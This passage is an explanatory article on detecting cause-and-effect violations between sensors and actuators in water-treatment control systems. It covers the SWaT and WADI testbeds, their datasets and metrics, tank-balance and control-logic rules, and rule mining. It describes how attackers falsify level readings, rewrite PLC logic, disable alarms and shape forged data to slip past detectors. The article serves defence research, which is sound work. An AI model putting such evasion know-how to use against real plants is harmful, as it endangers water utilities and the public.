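# Detecting cause-and-effect violations between sensors and actuators in industrial control systems with machine learning

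## Controllers, sensors and the SWaT water plant

An industrial control system runs a physical process such as water treatment, power generation or chemical production. Sensors measure the process, small, rugged computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs) turn the measurements into commands, and actuators, which in a water plant are mostly pumps and valves, carry them out. Someone who breaks into such a system can flood a tank or wreck a pump, and while this is happening each reading, taken alone, can still be in its usual range. For example, in a tank that fills and empties all day, a level of 790 mm, a running pump and a closed inlet valve are each normal. But if the pump draws water out and none flows in, the level has to fall, so a level that stays at 790 mm for ten minutes points to a false reading.

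Detecting a cause-and-effect violation means automatically noticing a combination like that one. Engineers can write down some of the relations by hand. Machine learning is used because a plant has dozens of signals, and a complete list of the relations between them is laborious to draw up and easy to get wrong.

### The control loop

A PLC repeats a short cycle, called a scan, for as long as the plant runs. In each scan it reads its sensors, runs its program on the readings and sends out the resulting commands. The physical process responds at its own speed, and the next scans read the changed values. Engineers often write the program in ladder logic, a graphical notation that resembles a wiring diagram of relays.

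In *Provable Adversarial Safety in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Castellanos, Maghenem and colleagues distinguish two kinds of variable in this loop. Physical variables, such as water levels, change continuously. Logic variables, such as the states of pumps and valves, jump between a few values (on, off, in transition) because PLC code switches them. A relation between a sensor and an actuator usually links a physical variable to a logic variable, so neither a pure physics model nor a reading of the code covers all such relations.

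Above the PLCs, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system provides the screens on which operators watch the plant. A server called the historian logs every signal at fixed intervals, and most of the detectors that researchers have tried on water plants use this log. If an attacker falsifies a reading on its way to the PLC, the historian may well store the false value, and a detector has only that value to work with.

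### Attacks on water-sector controllers

According to *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a warning that the FBI and six other US agencies published in April and updated in July, a group with ties to Iran had been disrupting PLCs in the water, energy and government sectors since at least March. The group used the manufacturers' own programming software to connect to controllers that their owners had left exposed to the internet. It then copied and altered the project files, which hold a controller's program and configuration. One victim's altered file kept the ladder logic for downstream functions but added instructions that overrode those maintaining safe operating limits. The group also changed the data on operators' displays and disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe condition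 without any warning.

An earlier campaign, which began in November 2023, compromised at least 75 devices in the United States, including Unitronics controllers at water utilities, and replaced their ladder logic with malicious code. In both cases the attackers controlled the program that was supposed to raise the alarm. This is a reason to add a second check, outside the controller, on whether valve states, flows and levels are still consistent with each other. The second check helps only if it gets its data by a route that the attacker has not also taken over.

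A cruder wave of attacks followed at the end of July 2026. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reported affected utilities in at least seven states and listed loss of pressure and flooding among the effects. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, added boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. Attackers targeted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that month, according to a later CISA count covered in SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). They mostly changed passwords and network addresses to lock operators out, which operators can notice without an anomaly detector. However, at least one organisation found altered project files only after it spotted discrepancies in the ladder logic at several sites, and a process check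 could help detect quiet changes of that kind.

### SWaT's six stages

No utility lets researchers attack its working plant, so they use testbeds. The best known is SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small but real treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD), where the research centre iTrust operates it. It produces about five gallons, or 19 litres, of filtered water a minute and runs on Allen-Bradley PLCs, a brand that also figures in the 2026 warnings. Each of its six stages has its own controller. Yoong, Palleti and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Systematically Deriving Defence Mechanisms from Functional Requirements of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe the process stage by stage:

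1. Raw water flows into a storage tank, T101.
2. Analysers measure the water's chemical properties, and dosing pumps add chemicals to correct them.
3. The dosed water collects in tank T301, from which a pump forces it through ultrafiltration membranes.
4. The filtered water collects in tank T401 and passes ultraviolet lamps that destroy leftover chlorine.
5. Reverse osmosis removes inorganic impurities.
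6. The plant stores the product, and uses water that reverse osmosis rejected to flush the ultrafiltration membranes, every 30 minutes or whenever the pressure drop across them gets too high.

The stages depend on one another. The level in T301 controls the pump that empties T101, and the level in T401 controls the pump that empties T301, so a false level reading in stage 3 can start or stop a pump in stage 1 at the wrong time. Castellanos and colleagues proved that SWaT's original design is safe when nobody attacks it, and that an attacker who controls a single actuator can drive the plant into an unsafe state.

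### Stage 1 in detail

Every recorded signal has a name, called a tag. The letters in a tag give the type of device and the first digit gives the stage, so LIT101 is a level sensor in stage 1. (Some authors write LIT-101.) The following tags matter for the raw water tank.

| Tag | Device | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| MV101 | Motorised valve | Lets raw water into tank T101 |
| FIT101 | Flow meter | Measures the inflow |
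| LIT101 | Level sensor | Measures the water level in T101 |
| P101 | Pump | Moves water out of T101 towards stage 3 |
| P102 | Standby pump | Takes over if P101 stops unexpectedly |
| FIT201 | Flow meter | Measures the outflow; its tag belongs to stage 2 |
| LIT301 | Level sensor | Measures the level in T301, which switches P101 |

Tanks T101 and T301 each have four level markers: Low Low, Low, High and High High. According to *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest on Industrial Control Systems* (Adepu and Mathur, 2018), the stage 1 controller, PLC1, opens MV101 when the water in T101 drops to Low and closes it when the water reaches High. It starts P101 when T301 drops to Low and stops it when T301 reaches High. Between Low and High, each device keeps its previous state. The same water level can therefore occur with the valve open or closed, and a detector needs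 some memory of how the tank reached that level to tell which is correct.

Adepu and Mathur describe an attack on this arrangement. At the start, MV101 is closed, P101 is off, and LIT301 reads 955 mm and is falling as stage 3 uses up its water. The attacker fixes the LIT101 reading at 790 mm. When T301 reaches Low, PLC1 starts P101 as programmed, and T101 begins to drain. PLC1 keeps receiving 790 mm, so it never opens the inlet valve. Once the true level falls to about 150 mm, the tank can no longer feed the pump. The flow at FIT201 drops to zero, and P101 runs dry, becomes noisy, and will overheat if nobody intervenes.

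Each signal has a normal value until the flow fails. The first violation is that the tank level at LIT101 stays constant while FIT201 shows water leaving and FIT101 shows none arriving. Later, P101 is on but FIT201 shows no flow. A detector that checks only the relation between pump and flow would raise its alarm when the pump was already in danger. Checking the tank level against the flows would reveal the problem early enough to save the pump.

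In one of SWaT's recorded attacks, the attackers turned off pump P101, the standby pump P102 started, and water kept flowing through FIT201. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, show this as a violation of the rule that FIT201 should read zero when P101 is off. An alarm is correct in this case, but an ordinary mechanical failure of P101 would set off the same alarm, even though the plant would be responding as designed.

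### The recorded data

Most of the research uses a few recordings from SWaT and its sister plant WADI (Water Distribution). The dates and contents below come from the release notes, iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* and SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)*.

| Recording | Without attacks | With attacks |
|---|---|---|
| SWaT, December 2015 | 7 days | 4 days, 41 launched attacks |
| SWaT, July 2019 | 3 hours | 1 hour, 6 attacks |
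| SWaT, December 2023 | 105 hours | None |
| WADI, first release | 14 days | 2 days, 15 attacks |

The 2015 recording is the standard benchmark. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment Systems* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes how it was made. The historian logged 51 signals once a second for 11 days, producing 946,722 rows. To simulate attacks, the team intercepted data packets on the plant network and substituted false sensor values before the packets reached the PLCs. One attack shut off P101 and held the LIT101 reading at 700 mm for 12 minutes to try to overflow the tank. Another raised the LIT301 reading to 1,100 mm, so the controller kept pumping water out of a tank that was actually running low.

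The early part of the recording can mislead checks of physical relations. The team started with empty tanks, and the plant needed five to six hours to settle, so the early "normal" rows are unusual. Nijsse and colleagues discard the first six hours. The original file also begins with half an hour in which staff were draining the raw water tank. LIT101 changes during that time although the meters show no flow in or out, which violates the tank's water balance without any attack. iTrust later issued a second version without those 30 minutes.

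The attack labels come from a log of start and end times, so they don't cover the recovery after an attack. After the 12-minute attack on LIT101, the readings took nearly two hours to return to their usual cycle. Alarms raised during that time count as false, even though the disturbance was real.

Researchers disagree on how many attacks the 2015 recording contains. iTrust gives 41, as does *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026). Goh and colleagues count 36, of which 26 hit a single point in a single stage. The usual explanation for the difference is that iTrust's list includes attempts with no physical impact. Nijsse and colleagues start from 36 but count 35, because they keep one row in every five seconds and treat each unbroken run of attack rows as one attack, which merges two attacks that have no normal row between them. The total affects a detector's score, since a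 detector that catches 20 attacks has found 49% of 41, 56% of 36 or 57% of 35. *Intrusion Detection in Binary Process Data* (2020) reports that 18 of the 41 attacks had no observable influence on the process.

The 2019 recording is short, but it includes attacks from a different year. The 2023 recording has no attacks, so it is useful for measuring false alarms. SWaT can either recycle its treated water in a closed loop or send it to WADI, according to SUTD's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*. The operators ran SWaT and WADI as one linked system for the last 100 hours of the 2023 recording, so a model trained on the 2015 data would be applied to a somewhat different plant in those hours.

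WADI imitates a town's water supply network, with a primary grid that supplies the water, a secondary grid that distributes it to six consumer tanks, and a return line for the excess. It has 123 signals to SWaT's 51, and its attacks are shorter, lasting between 2 and 30 minutes. In 2019 iTrust removed data from periods when the plant was unstable and corrected the dates in the attack table, so results on the two versions are not strictly comparable. Merging attacks shortens the list here too, from 15 to 14 in the work of Nijsse and colleagues.

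### Training a detector and scoring it

An anomaly detector is a program that raises an alarm when a stretch of readings looks wrong. In supervised training, a model learns to tell normal readings from attacks using examples that somebody has labelled. Real plants have almost no labelled attacks. SWaT has some, but *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate industrial intrusion detection, objects that its attacks never repeat, so it is hard to tell from the data whether a detector recognises a given class of attack. Rule-derived labels are one way around the shortage, because they come from process rules and need no attack annotations.

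Normal-only training uses only attack-free data. In a typical detector, by Nijsse and colleagues, a neural network compresses ten consecutive rows (50 seconds of plant data) into 24 numbers and then rebuilds the rows from them. It learns to do this accurately for normal operation, so a large rebuilding error suggests unfamiliar behavior. The alarm threshold is the 99.5th percentile of the errors on attack-free data held back from training.

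A detector trained only on normal data is liable to treat unfamiliar behaviour as an anomaly, even when it isn't dangerous. Two changes in the SWaT data could trigger this error. Abdelaty, Doriguzzi-Corin and Siracusa (2020) found in *DAICS* that P102 has only one state in the training data but takes on a second, legitimate state in the test data. The conductivity sensor AIT201 ranges from 251 to 272 microsiemens per centimetre in the training data and from 168 to 267 in the test data.

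Four measures of a detector's performance come from a table that sorts each row of data by whether an attack was under way and whether the detector raised an alarm. The row totals here are the actual totals for the 2015 attack file, taken from *DKD-KAN* (2026), but the detector is hypothetical.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack under way | 36,000 | 18,621 | 54,621 |
| Normal operation | 1,000 | 394,298 | 395,298 |

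- Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 36,000 / 37,000 = 0.97.
- Recall is the share of attack rows that set off an alarm: 36,000 / 54,621 = 0.66.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and comes to 0.79. It is high only if both are high.
- The false alarm rate is the share of normal rows that set off an alarm: 1,000 / 395,298 = 0.25%.

Plain accuracy would be a poor measure, since a detector that never raised an alarm would be right on the 88% of rows that are normal.

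F1 can also mislead because long attacks count for more than short ones. The longest attack in the recording, a disruption of the filtration stage, lasts about ten hours, or 36,000 rows at one row a second. The imaginary detector could have got its whole score from that attack and missed all the others, in which case its recall counted by attacks would be 1 in 36, or 3%. Nijsse and colleagues found the same effect when they studied attackers who deliberately make a detector miss chosen attacks. Making it miss three attacks changed the overall F1 by less than 0.01. *SoK* argues that on SWaT it is reasonable to count an attack as found if the alarm sounds at any point during it.

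Similarly, the false alarm rate doesn't show how the false alarms are spread over time. The 1,000 false rows might be one 17-minute episode that an operator could investigate and dismiss. They might also be 1,000 separate one-second alarms over some 110 hours of normal running, or about 220 a day, which no control room would tolerate for long.

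## What counts as a cause-and-effect violation

Whether an alarm is false depends on what the detector is meant to detect. The labels in the SWaT dataset mark when someone was attacking the plant, but an attack and a cause-and-effect violation can each occur without the other.

Joshi, Zahid and colleagues (2026), in *Ti-iLSTM*, define an anomaly as a violation of the expected cause-and-effect relations among sensors, actuators and control logic. Individual values may look plausible even when the relation between them is violated. The possible causes they list include stealthy attacks, manipulated sensors, actuator faults and process disturbances, so the definition does not tie an anomaly to any one cause.

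A process rule predicts one signal from others, using a relation that should hold in normal operation. The residual is the difference between the prediction and the measurement, and the tolerance is the largest residual that still counts as normal. A violation is a stretch of recorded data in which the rule applies and the residual exceeds the tolerance. False data that fit the rules therefore contain no violation, however serious the problem in the plant.

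### Physical response and control logic

Cause-and-effect violations can occur in either direction around the control loop. In a physical-response violation, an actuator acts and the process does not respond as physics requires, such as when pump P101 is on but no water flows, or the process changes with no cause. In a control-logic violation, an actuator does something the controller's program would not have commanded for the current readings, such as valve MV101 staying open when tank T101 is at High.

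*LEARN-TS* (2026), a detector that puts written rules into a language model's prompt, has a SWaT rule for each kind of violation, physical and logical. The physical rule is that a running pump should produce a positive response at its flow sensor after a short delay. The logical rule is that once a tank has filled past its upper mark, either its inlet must shut or the pump that empties it must start. This rule is looser than SWaT's real program, in which PLC1 closes MV101 at High whether or not P101 is running. An attacker who held MV101 open while P101 was running would satisfy the written rule but violate the program's logic.

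*Control Behavior Integrity for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (Adepu, Brasser and colleagues, 2018) avoids such gaps by running the control program itself. Its monitor, Scadman, merges the code of all six SWaT controllers and checks the plant in two steps per cycle. It first predicts the sensor values from the previous cycle's state and commands, and compares them with the reported values. If they agree, it runs the merged code on the reported values and compares the resulting commands with those the real controllers sent. The physical check has to come first because a controller that receives a false tank level will respond to it exactly as programmed, so a logic check alone would not detect the problem.

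### Ranges, outliers, faults and attacks

Operators already have alarms for values outside a safe range. According to *Code Integrity Attestation for PLCs using Black Box Neural Network Predictions* (2021), a true reading outside that range means that the plant has become unsafe, for instance because a tank is close to overflowing. A tank that starts empty, as SWaT's did in 2015, is also outside its usual range, but it breaks no cause-and-effect rule because the valve is open and the level rises at the proper rate. If a plant drained and refilled its tank every weekend, the low readings would not be statistically unusual either.

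A statistical outlier is a value that is rare compared with past data. SWaT's chemical analysers drifted by up to 18 standard deviations between the normal and attack recordings. Nijsse and colleagues attribute this drift to used-up reagents and dirty probes, not manipulation. The drift and a scaling error in the software held their detector's F1 score at 0.27. Removing the analysers and fixing the error raised it to 0.756.

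Equipment failures and attacks can also leave no trace in the data. If the standby pump P102 seizes while P101 is running, every signal stays normal until P102 has to start. Similarly, an attacker who sends an "open" command to a valve that is already open does not change the process.

Finally, a violation can occur with no attack and no fault. For example, when iTrust's staff drained the raw water tank for half an hour, the tank's water balance failed because water left by a route that no meter covered. An engineer could add the condition "no manual draining" to the rule, but a detector can use that condition only if some signal shows when draining occurs.

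### The two residuals

The simplest physical rule links a pump or valve to the flow meter behind it. Nijsse and colleagues write its residual as

flow residual = F − s × F_nom

where F is the measured flow, F_nom is the nominal flow (the usual flow when the actuator is on), and s is 1 when the actuator is on and 0 when it is off. All the flows are in cubic metres per hour. Suppose that P101 normally delivers 2.5 m³/h. If it is on and FIT201 reads zero, the residual is −2.5 m³/h. If it is off and FIT201 reads 2.5, the residual is +2.5 m³/h. Where several devices sit on one pipe, Adepu and colleagues multiply the flow by the state of each, so a single closed valve brings the prediction down to zero.

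The other standard rule is conservation of water in a tank:

A × dL/dt = Q_in − Q_out

Here A is the tank's cross-section in square metres, dL/dt is the rate at which the level changes in metres per hour, and Q_in and Q_out are the inflow and outflow in cubic metres per hour. Both sides are therefore in m³/h. A historian stores samples, so in practice a detector compares the change in level between two samples, ΔL, with the change that the flows predict:

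level residual = ΔL − (Δt / A) × (Q_in − Q_out)

The time step Δt is in hours, and the result is a length, usually converted to millimetres. Nijsse and colleagues add a constant to the prediction to account for unmetered losses and sensor bias.

In an imaginary tank with a cross-section of 1.5 m², no inflow and an outflow of 2.5 m³/h, the level should fall by 27.8 mm per minute. If the sensor reading stays at 790 mm for ten minutes, it ends up 278 mm too high.

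The tank balance works only where meters cover the pipes, although for SWaT's T401 the inflow alone is enough because the outflow hardly varies. In WADI, the simulated consumers draw water that no meter records, and Nijsse and colleagues found no reliable tank balance there.

### Delays and time windows

Both formulas describe steady operation. Adepu and colleagues point out that a valve may not close within one scan cycle, so a model that assumes instant closure predicts zero inflow while some water still arrives. Nijsse and colleagues deal with this by skipping the pump-to-flow check on rows where the actuator is switching, so the check can't detect violations during those short periods.

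Level checks also need time because the error from a frozen reading grows slowly. In the imaginary tank, the error is only 0.46 mm after one second and takes about 11 seconds to exceed the 5 mm tolerance that Adepu and colleagues use for tank levels. The detector catches the error only if it lets it build up. If it restarts its prediction from the reported level every second, it compares 0.46 mm with 5 mm each time and never raises an alarm.

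The same arithmetic applies to slow forgeries. Abdelaty and colleagues describe a SWaT attack in which the reported level fell by 0.5 mm per second for seven minutes, a total of 210 mm but very little in any one second. Scadman normally restarts from the reported values in each cycle, and Adepu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could push the plant slowly within the margins. They expect the safety limits in the PLC code to contain the damage, but the limits can do this only if they act on true readings. They also suggest simulating several cycles in a row, though this makes the predictions less precise.

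Small errors also add up, which reduces precision. If a flow meter on the imaginary tank reads 0.05 m³/h too high, the predicted level drifts by 33 mm per hour and passes the 5 mm tolerance after nine minutes, even though nothing is wrong in the plant. A time window therefore has to be long enough for the effect to exceed the noise but short enough to keep the meters' accumulated error small. Adepu and Mathur average the gap between estimated and measured level over a number of samples, which keeps one noisy reading from causing an alarm.

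Control-logic rules can raise false alarms when the level is near a marker. If the monitor's estimate is still a millimetre above Low when the real level reaches it, the real valve opens one step earlier than the monitor's estimate implies. Scadman therefore runs the control code on the reading, on the reading plus a margin and on the reading minus a margin, and accepts any command that one of the runs produces. At the 5 mm tolerance, the extra runs reduced its false alarm rate from 0.36% to zero.

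### Rules for one state and rules for all states

Adepu and Mathur distinguish between state-dependent rules, which hold only while the plant is in a given state, and state-agnostic rules, which should always hold. "If MV101 is open, FIT101 shows flow" is state-dependent. It does not apply while the valve is closed, so detecting a leak through the closed valve requires a second rule, "if MV101 is closed, FIT101 is near zero". The flow residual above combines both rules, because the nominal flow drops out of the formula when s is 0.

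The tank balance holds whether the valve is open or closed and whether or not the pump is running, so it is useful even in combinations of valve and pump states that the engineers did not anticipate. It does assume that all the water passes through the meters.

Control-logic rules depend on the system's state, because the control program specifies what to do in each state. MV101, for example, must be open when the level is at Low and closed when it is at High. Between these markers the valve keeps its position, so the rule has to restrict changes in position, and the valve may not move unless the level has reached a marker. The relevant state can also be in a different stage, as with P101, which follows the level in T301.

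### Five cases in stage 1

The table applies both kinds of rule to five situations that are harder to classify.

| Situation | Physical response | Control logic |
|---|---|---|
| Someone opens MV101 while T101 is full | Intact until the tank overflows | Broken |
| LIT101 freezes | Broken when inflow and outflow differ | Usually intact |
| P101 stops and P102 takes over | Depends on whether the rule includes P102 | Broken if P101 should be running |
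| Forged readings agree with each other | Intact | Intact |
| MV101 sticks | Depends on what the tag records | Depends on what the tag records |

Abdelaty and colleagues report that in the first SWaT attack, the attackers switched a motorised valve from closed to open for 15 minutes to make a tank overflow. If MV101 opens when T101 is already full, the flow meter FIT101 shows the inflow and the level reading from LIT101 rises as the balance predicts. The readings obey the physical rules but break the program's rule, because PLC1 would never open the valve at that level. The balance fails once the tank overflows, because the level stops rising while water still flows in, but by then the attack has succeeded.

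The attackers froze the LIT101 level reading at 700 mm in two attacks with opposite aims. In attack 21 they kept the inlet valve open for 12 minutes to overflow the tank, according to *Detecting Cyberattacks in Industrial Control Systems Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018). In attack 30 they kept P101 running for 20 minutes to empty it, according to *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019). The tank balance distinguishes the two attacks because it predicts a rising level when inflow exceeds outflow and a falling level when outflow exceeds inflow. The logic check helps less because the program would leave the valve as it was, open or closed, as long as 700 mm lies between Low and High.

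The level should stay constant when inflow matches outflow, so a constant level is not always a violation. Joshi and colleagues use a simpler rule, under which LIT101 must change measurably whenever P101 is on. Because this rule leaves out the inflow, which also affects the level, it marks normal operation as anomalous when MV101 is open and the flows are in balance.

A falsified level can also change over time. In attack 16, the attackers lowered the LIT301 reading by 1 mm per second while the metered flows were filling the tank. Nijsse and colleagues sample one row every five seconds, so they see the reading fall by 5 mm per row when it should rise.

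In the recorded attack on P101, the standby pump P102 takes over, which violates the rule that links FIT201 to P101 alone. Rewriting the rule as "flow if P101 or P102 is on" correctly removes the violation, because the water is behaving as it should. A control-logic alarm is still appropriate if T301 had not reached High when P101 stopped, because the program would have kept the pump on.

If an attacker falsifies every signal a rule uses so that the signals agree with one another, the rule still holds. Adepu and colleagues argue that this is hard in a plant with several controllers. Someone who has taken over PLC1 can run P101 and report it as off, but the flow at FIT201 and the rising level in T301 reach the monitor through other controllers. Scadman would detect the mismatch, although it could not tell which controller was compromised. An attacker who controls all of them can report consistent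 false data for the whole plant.

Nijsse and colleagues tested a simple way to falsify readings while largely keeping to the rules. They cut genuine recordings into 12 blocks and reordered them. This broke rules in only 0.12% to 0.36% of rows, where the blocks joined, which is below the 1% their check allows. When they instead adjusted falsified data until the readings satisfied the rules, one flow meter ended up at −62 m³/h, which a simple range check would catch. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* notes that the attackers in the recorded SWaT attacks usually made no effort to hide the physical effects, so those attacks are a poor test of this kind of concealment.

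A stuck valve can be either a physical-response violation or a control-logic violation, depending on what its tag records. Suppose PLC1 tells MV101 to close and the valve jams half-open. If the MV101 tag records the command, the data show water flowing through a closed valve, which is a physical-response violation. If the tag records the valve's actual position, the flow is as expected, but the control logic is violated because the program would have closed the valve. The alarm is correct in both cases, and Adepu and colleagues count such faults among those an operator would want to know about.

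### What "cause" means

All these rules treat some signals as causes and others as effects. The strongest reason for this is knowledge of the plant. A pipe runs from MV101 to T101, so water that flows through the valve ends up in the tank. The direction of cause and effect is even clearer in the control logic, because the ladder logic makes the valve open when the level is low.

*A Causality-Inspired Approach for Anomaly Detection in a Water Treatment Testbed* (2022) uses such knowledge to treat actuators as causes and sensors as effects. It trains a neural network to predict LIT101 from the recent states of P101 and P102 and the sensor's own past. A second network predicts LIT301 from dosing pumps in stage 2, which is an odd choice because a dosing pump adds very little water. The dosing pumps probably predict the level because they run when P101 is sending water past them, so they would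 be correlated with the cause without being the cause themselves. The paper's formal causal estimate does not settle whether they affect the level, because it assumes that link and measures how a possible attack affects the networks' prediction errors.

The paper also explains the difference between observing and intervening, using Judea Pearl's notation. P(e | c) is the probability of an effect e when one observes c, while P(e | do(c)) is its probability when someone sets c. For MV101, the two probabilities differ greatly. In normal data, the valve opens only after the level has dropped to Low, so the tank has room when the valve is open. Forcing the valve open at High makes the tank overflow, an event absent from normal data.

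A model that learns only from logs picks up whatever patterns help it predict the next values, causal or not. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* interprets its model's attention weights, which show how strongly the model uses one signal to predict another, as causal links. It interprets attention from the pressure sensor DPIT301 to the valve MV303 as feedback through the controller, which is plausible. It also interprets attention from the stage 6 pump P602 to the inlet valve MV101 as an effect spreading from the pump, but the weights could look the same if both devices were following the plant's regular cycle.

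A similar thing happens with plain regression. Nijsse and colleagues fitted the change in each tank's level to all the flow meters in the plant, and the balances included meters from other stages. These terms were negligible, and dropping them lowered the share of variation that the fit explained by at most 0.005. But the researchers identified them as irrelevant from knowledge of the pipes.

Passive logs can show that a relation held under the recorded conditions, which signal moved first, and how large the response was. If an engineer supplies the form of the rule, that is enough to estimate a nominal flow or a tank's cross-section. Logs cannot distinguish a cause from another signal that always switches at the same moment, and they contain nothing about situations that the control program never allows. A stable correlation may be enough for a detector to raise an alarm. But when the plant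 changes its mode of operation, a correlation that depended on the old schedule breaks without any fault, while the tank balance still holds.

### Learning causes by intervention

The remaining option is to change something in the system and observe the effect. This is risky on a live water plant, so researchers tend to use simulators. *Learning from Mutants* (2018) makes small changes to SWaT's control code and learns rules from the resulting behaviour. SUTD's simulator suits this because its control part is translated directly from the PLC programs.

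*SCAPHY* (Ike, Phan and colleagues, 2022) intervenes on the actuators instead. It loads a plant's configuration into a simulation engine, switches one device at a time and records how the process changes over the following scan cycles, until the changes become negligible. Every trial starts from the same initial state. The device's impact score is the size of the response relative to the largest possible one. In the paper's worked example, a level that drops from 9.19 to 6.02 cm in one cycle, with a lower limit of zero, scores −0.34. Because SCAPHY tests devices individually, it does not measure how they behave in combination.

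In operation, SCAPHY compares the commands that leave the operators' computers with these known effects. It raises an alarm if a command puts two devices into states that work against each other or drives the process outside its calibrated range. It also checks whether the software on those computers behaves normally for its current stage of work. The motivating example is the 2021 incident at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, where, according to Ike and colleagues, an intruder used the ordinary operator screen to raise the sodium hydroxide dose from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. The command was of a normal type, and only its effect on the water was abnormal. SCAPHY detected 95% of 40 attacks in 24 test scenarios, with 3.5% false positives.

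SCAPHY's successor, BRIDGE, has the same lead author. In *Bridging Both Worlds in Semantics and Time*, Ike, Landen and colleagues (2023) criticise SCAPHY for analysing the commands and the process separately, which produces alerts that nobody can connect. BRIDGE estimates how long a process takes to respond, waits that long after a suspicious command, then looks for an abnormal effect. It ignores process anomalies that no suspicious command preceded, since an effect cannot come before its cause. In the paper's new tests, BRIDGE had a detection rate of 98.3% and a false positive rate of 0.8%, against 78.3% and 13.7% for SCAPHY.

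This removes many false alarms but also limits what the system can detect. Many of the SWaT attackers falsified sensor values in transit to the PLCs and sent no operator command. BRIDGE would discard the resulting violations along with the harmless ones.

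## Where the rules come from

A tank-balance rule needs the tank's cross-section, a flow rule needs a nominal flow, and a control-logic rule has to match what the controller's program does. Every rule also needs a tolerance. Engineers can take much of this information from design documents, or programs can extract it from logs of normal operation, a controller's inputs and outputs, or simulated runs of altered control code. A system published in April 2026 also uses a language model, though for less of the work than one might expect.

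### Design documents

For *Using Process Invariants to Detect Cyber Attacks on a Water Treatment System* (2016), Adepu and Mathur started with one rule, which they derived from a single sub-process and coded into the controller there. They then launched three types of stealthy attack in different states of the plant, to make a tank overflow and to reduce output. Even this simple experiment showed them that such checks would be hard to run in an operating plant. Their *Distributed Detection of Single-Stage Multipoint Cyber Attacks in a Water Treatment Plant*, also from 2016, covers attacks that compromise two or more sensors or actuators in one stage.

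Their rules for SWaT now form a list of 23, which Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, re-implemented. Each rule has a condition, a required state and a delay. Four of them are:

| Condition | Required state | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| LIT101 at or below 500 mm | MV101 open | 12 s |
| LIT101 at or below 250 mm | P101 and P102 both off | 2 s |
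| LIT301 at or below 800 mm | P101 or P102 on | 12 s |
| AIT201 above 260 and FIT201 above 0.5 | Dosing pumps P201 and P202 both off | 2 s |

To write the first rule, an engineer needs to know that MV101 fills tank T101, that the program opens it at 500 mm, and that the valve takes several seconds to open. If the rule didn't allow for that delay, it would raise a false alarm every time the tank started to refill. The third rule includes the standby pump, P102, because the engineer knows it exists, even if it has never run.

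All four are control-logic rules, so drifting analysers or a falsified tank level don't break them. Engineers can write physical rules the same way, such as the one linking MV101 to FIT101.

A common aid is a design graph, a drawing of the tanks, sensors and actuators with the flows of water and control between them. In *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection*, Feng, Palleti and colleagues (2019) derive two rules from such a graph. Their example also shows how easily a hand-written rule can be wrong. They correctly write that the inlet valve, MV101, should be open when the tank is Low, but the printed rule has High instead. A detector using that rule would raise an alarm whenever the tank was full and the valve was closed.

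Correctly copied rules can fail too, because a plant never matches its design exactly. One hand-derived rule for WADI required a certain valve to be off when a tank level was below 60, and it caused 55 false positives. When Feng and colleagues took the threshold from the plant's data instead, they got 59.04 and the false positives disappeared.

Hand-written lists are also incomplete. Feng and colleagues obtained 22 rules for WADI with help from the plant's operators, but none could reveal an attack on two of the pumps. Their SWaT list had 38 rules, while Adepu and Mathur's has 23, so even a small, well-studied plant has no agreed complete set. Most hand-written rules connect devices in the same stage or neighbouring ones, because those are the connections an engineer sees on the drawing.

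In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks on Data-Driven Invariant Checkers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Maiti, Yoong and colleagues try to reduce the gaps by deriving rules from the plant's requirements instead of its devices. Each low-level requirement, such as keeping a tank supplied, gives one rule covering all the sensors and actuators that serve it. This still takes a good deal of manual work, but the rules are ready before the plant runs, which is impossible for methods based on logs.

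Jia and colleagues describe the rules as part of the PLC program, and Adepu and Mathur put their first rule there as well. Attackers who replace a controller's ladder logic would therefore delete those rules too.

### Mining rules from logs

Feng and colleagues derived their rules with almost no input from engineers by applying association rule mining, which retailers use to find products that customers buy together. They treated each second of the plant's log as a shopping basket whose items are the simple statements, or predicates, that were true in that second.

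For actuators, the predicates are simple states such as "P101 is on" and "P101 is off". Sensors have endless possible values, so the method builds two kinds of predicate for them. The first kind describes how a reading changes from one second to the next. A tank level rises, falls or stays flat depending on which valves and pumps are running, so its changes fall into several groups. The method fits a mixture of normal distributions to the changes and records which distribution each change most probably came from. It chooses the number of distributions using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that favours a good fit and penalises extra parameters. It treats a change that is improbable under every distribution as an outlier.

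The second kind of predicate describes the thresholds at which actuators switch. For each type of switch, the method collects all sensor readings from the moments when it happens and looks for a reading that is always nearly the same, or that a linear formula can predict from other readings. If MV101 always opens when LIT101 is close to 500 mm, for example, the method creates the predicates "LIT101 is below 500 minus a small margin" and "LIT101 is above 500 plus a small margin", without being given the Low marker.

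A rule has the form X ⇒ Y, where X and Y are sets of predicates. It qualifies if, over five days (432,000 seconds), Y was true in every second in which X was true. This condition is strict, because one noisy reading is enough to disqualify a correct rule. However, a coincidence that lasted all five days would still qualify.

Two filters thin out the candidates. One removes redundant rules, meaning those whose predicates are all contained in a longer rule that is true in exactly the same seconds. The other requires support, the share of seconds in which all the predicates of a rule are true together:

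support > max(γ × support of the rarest predicate, θ)

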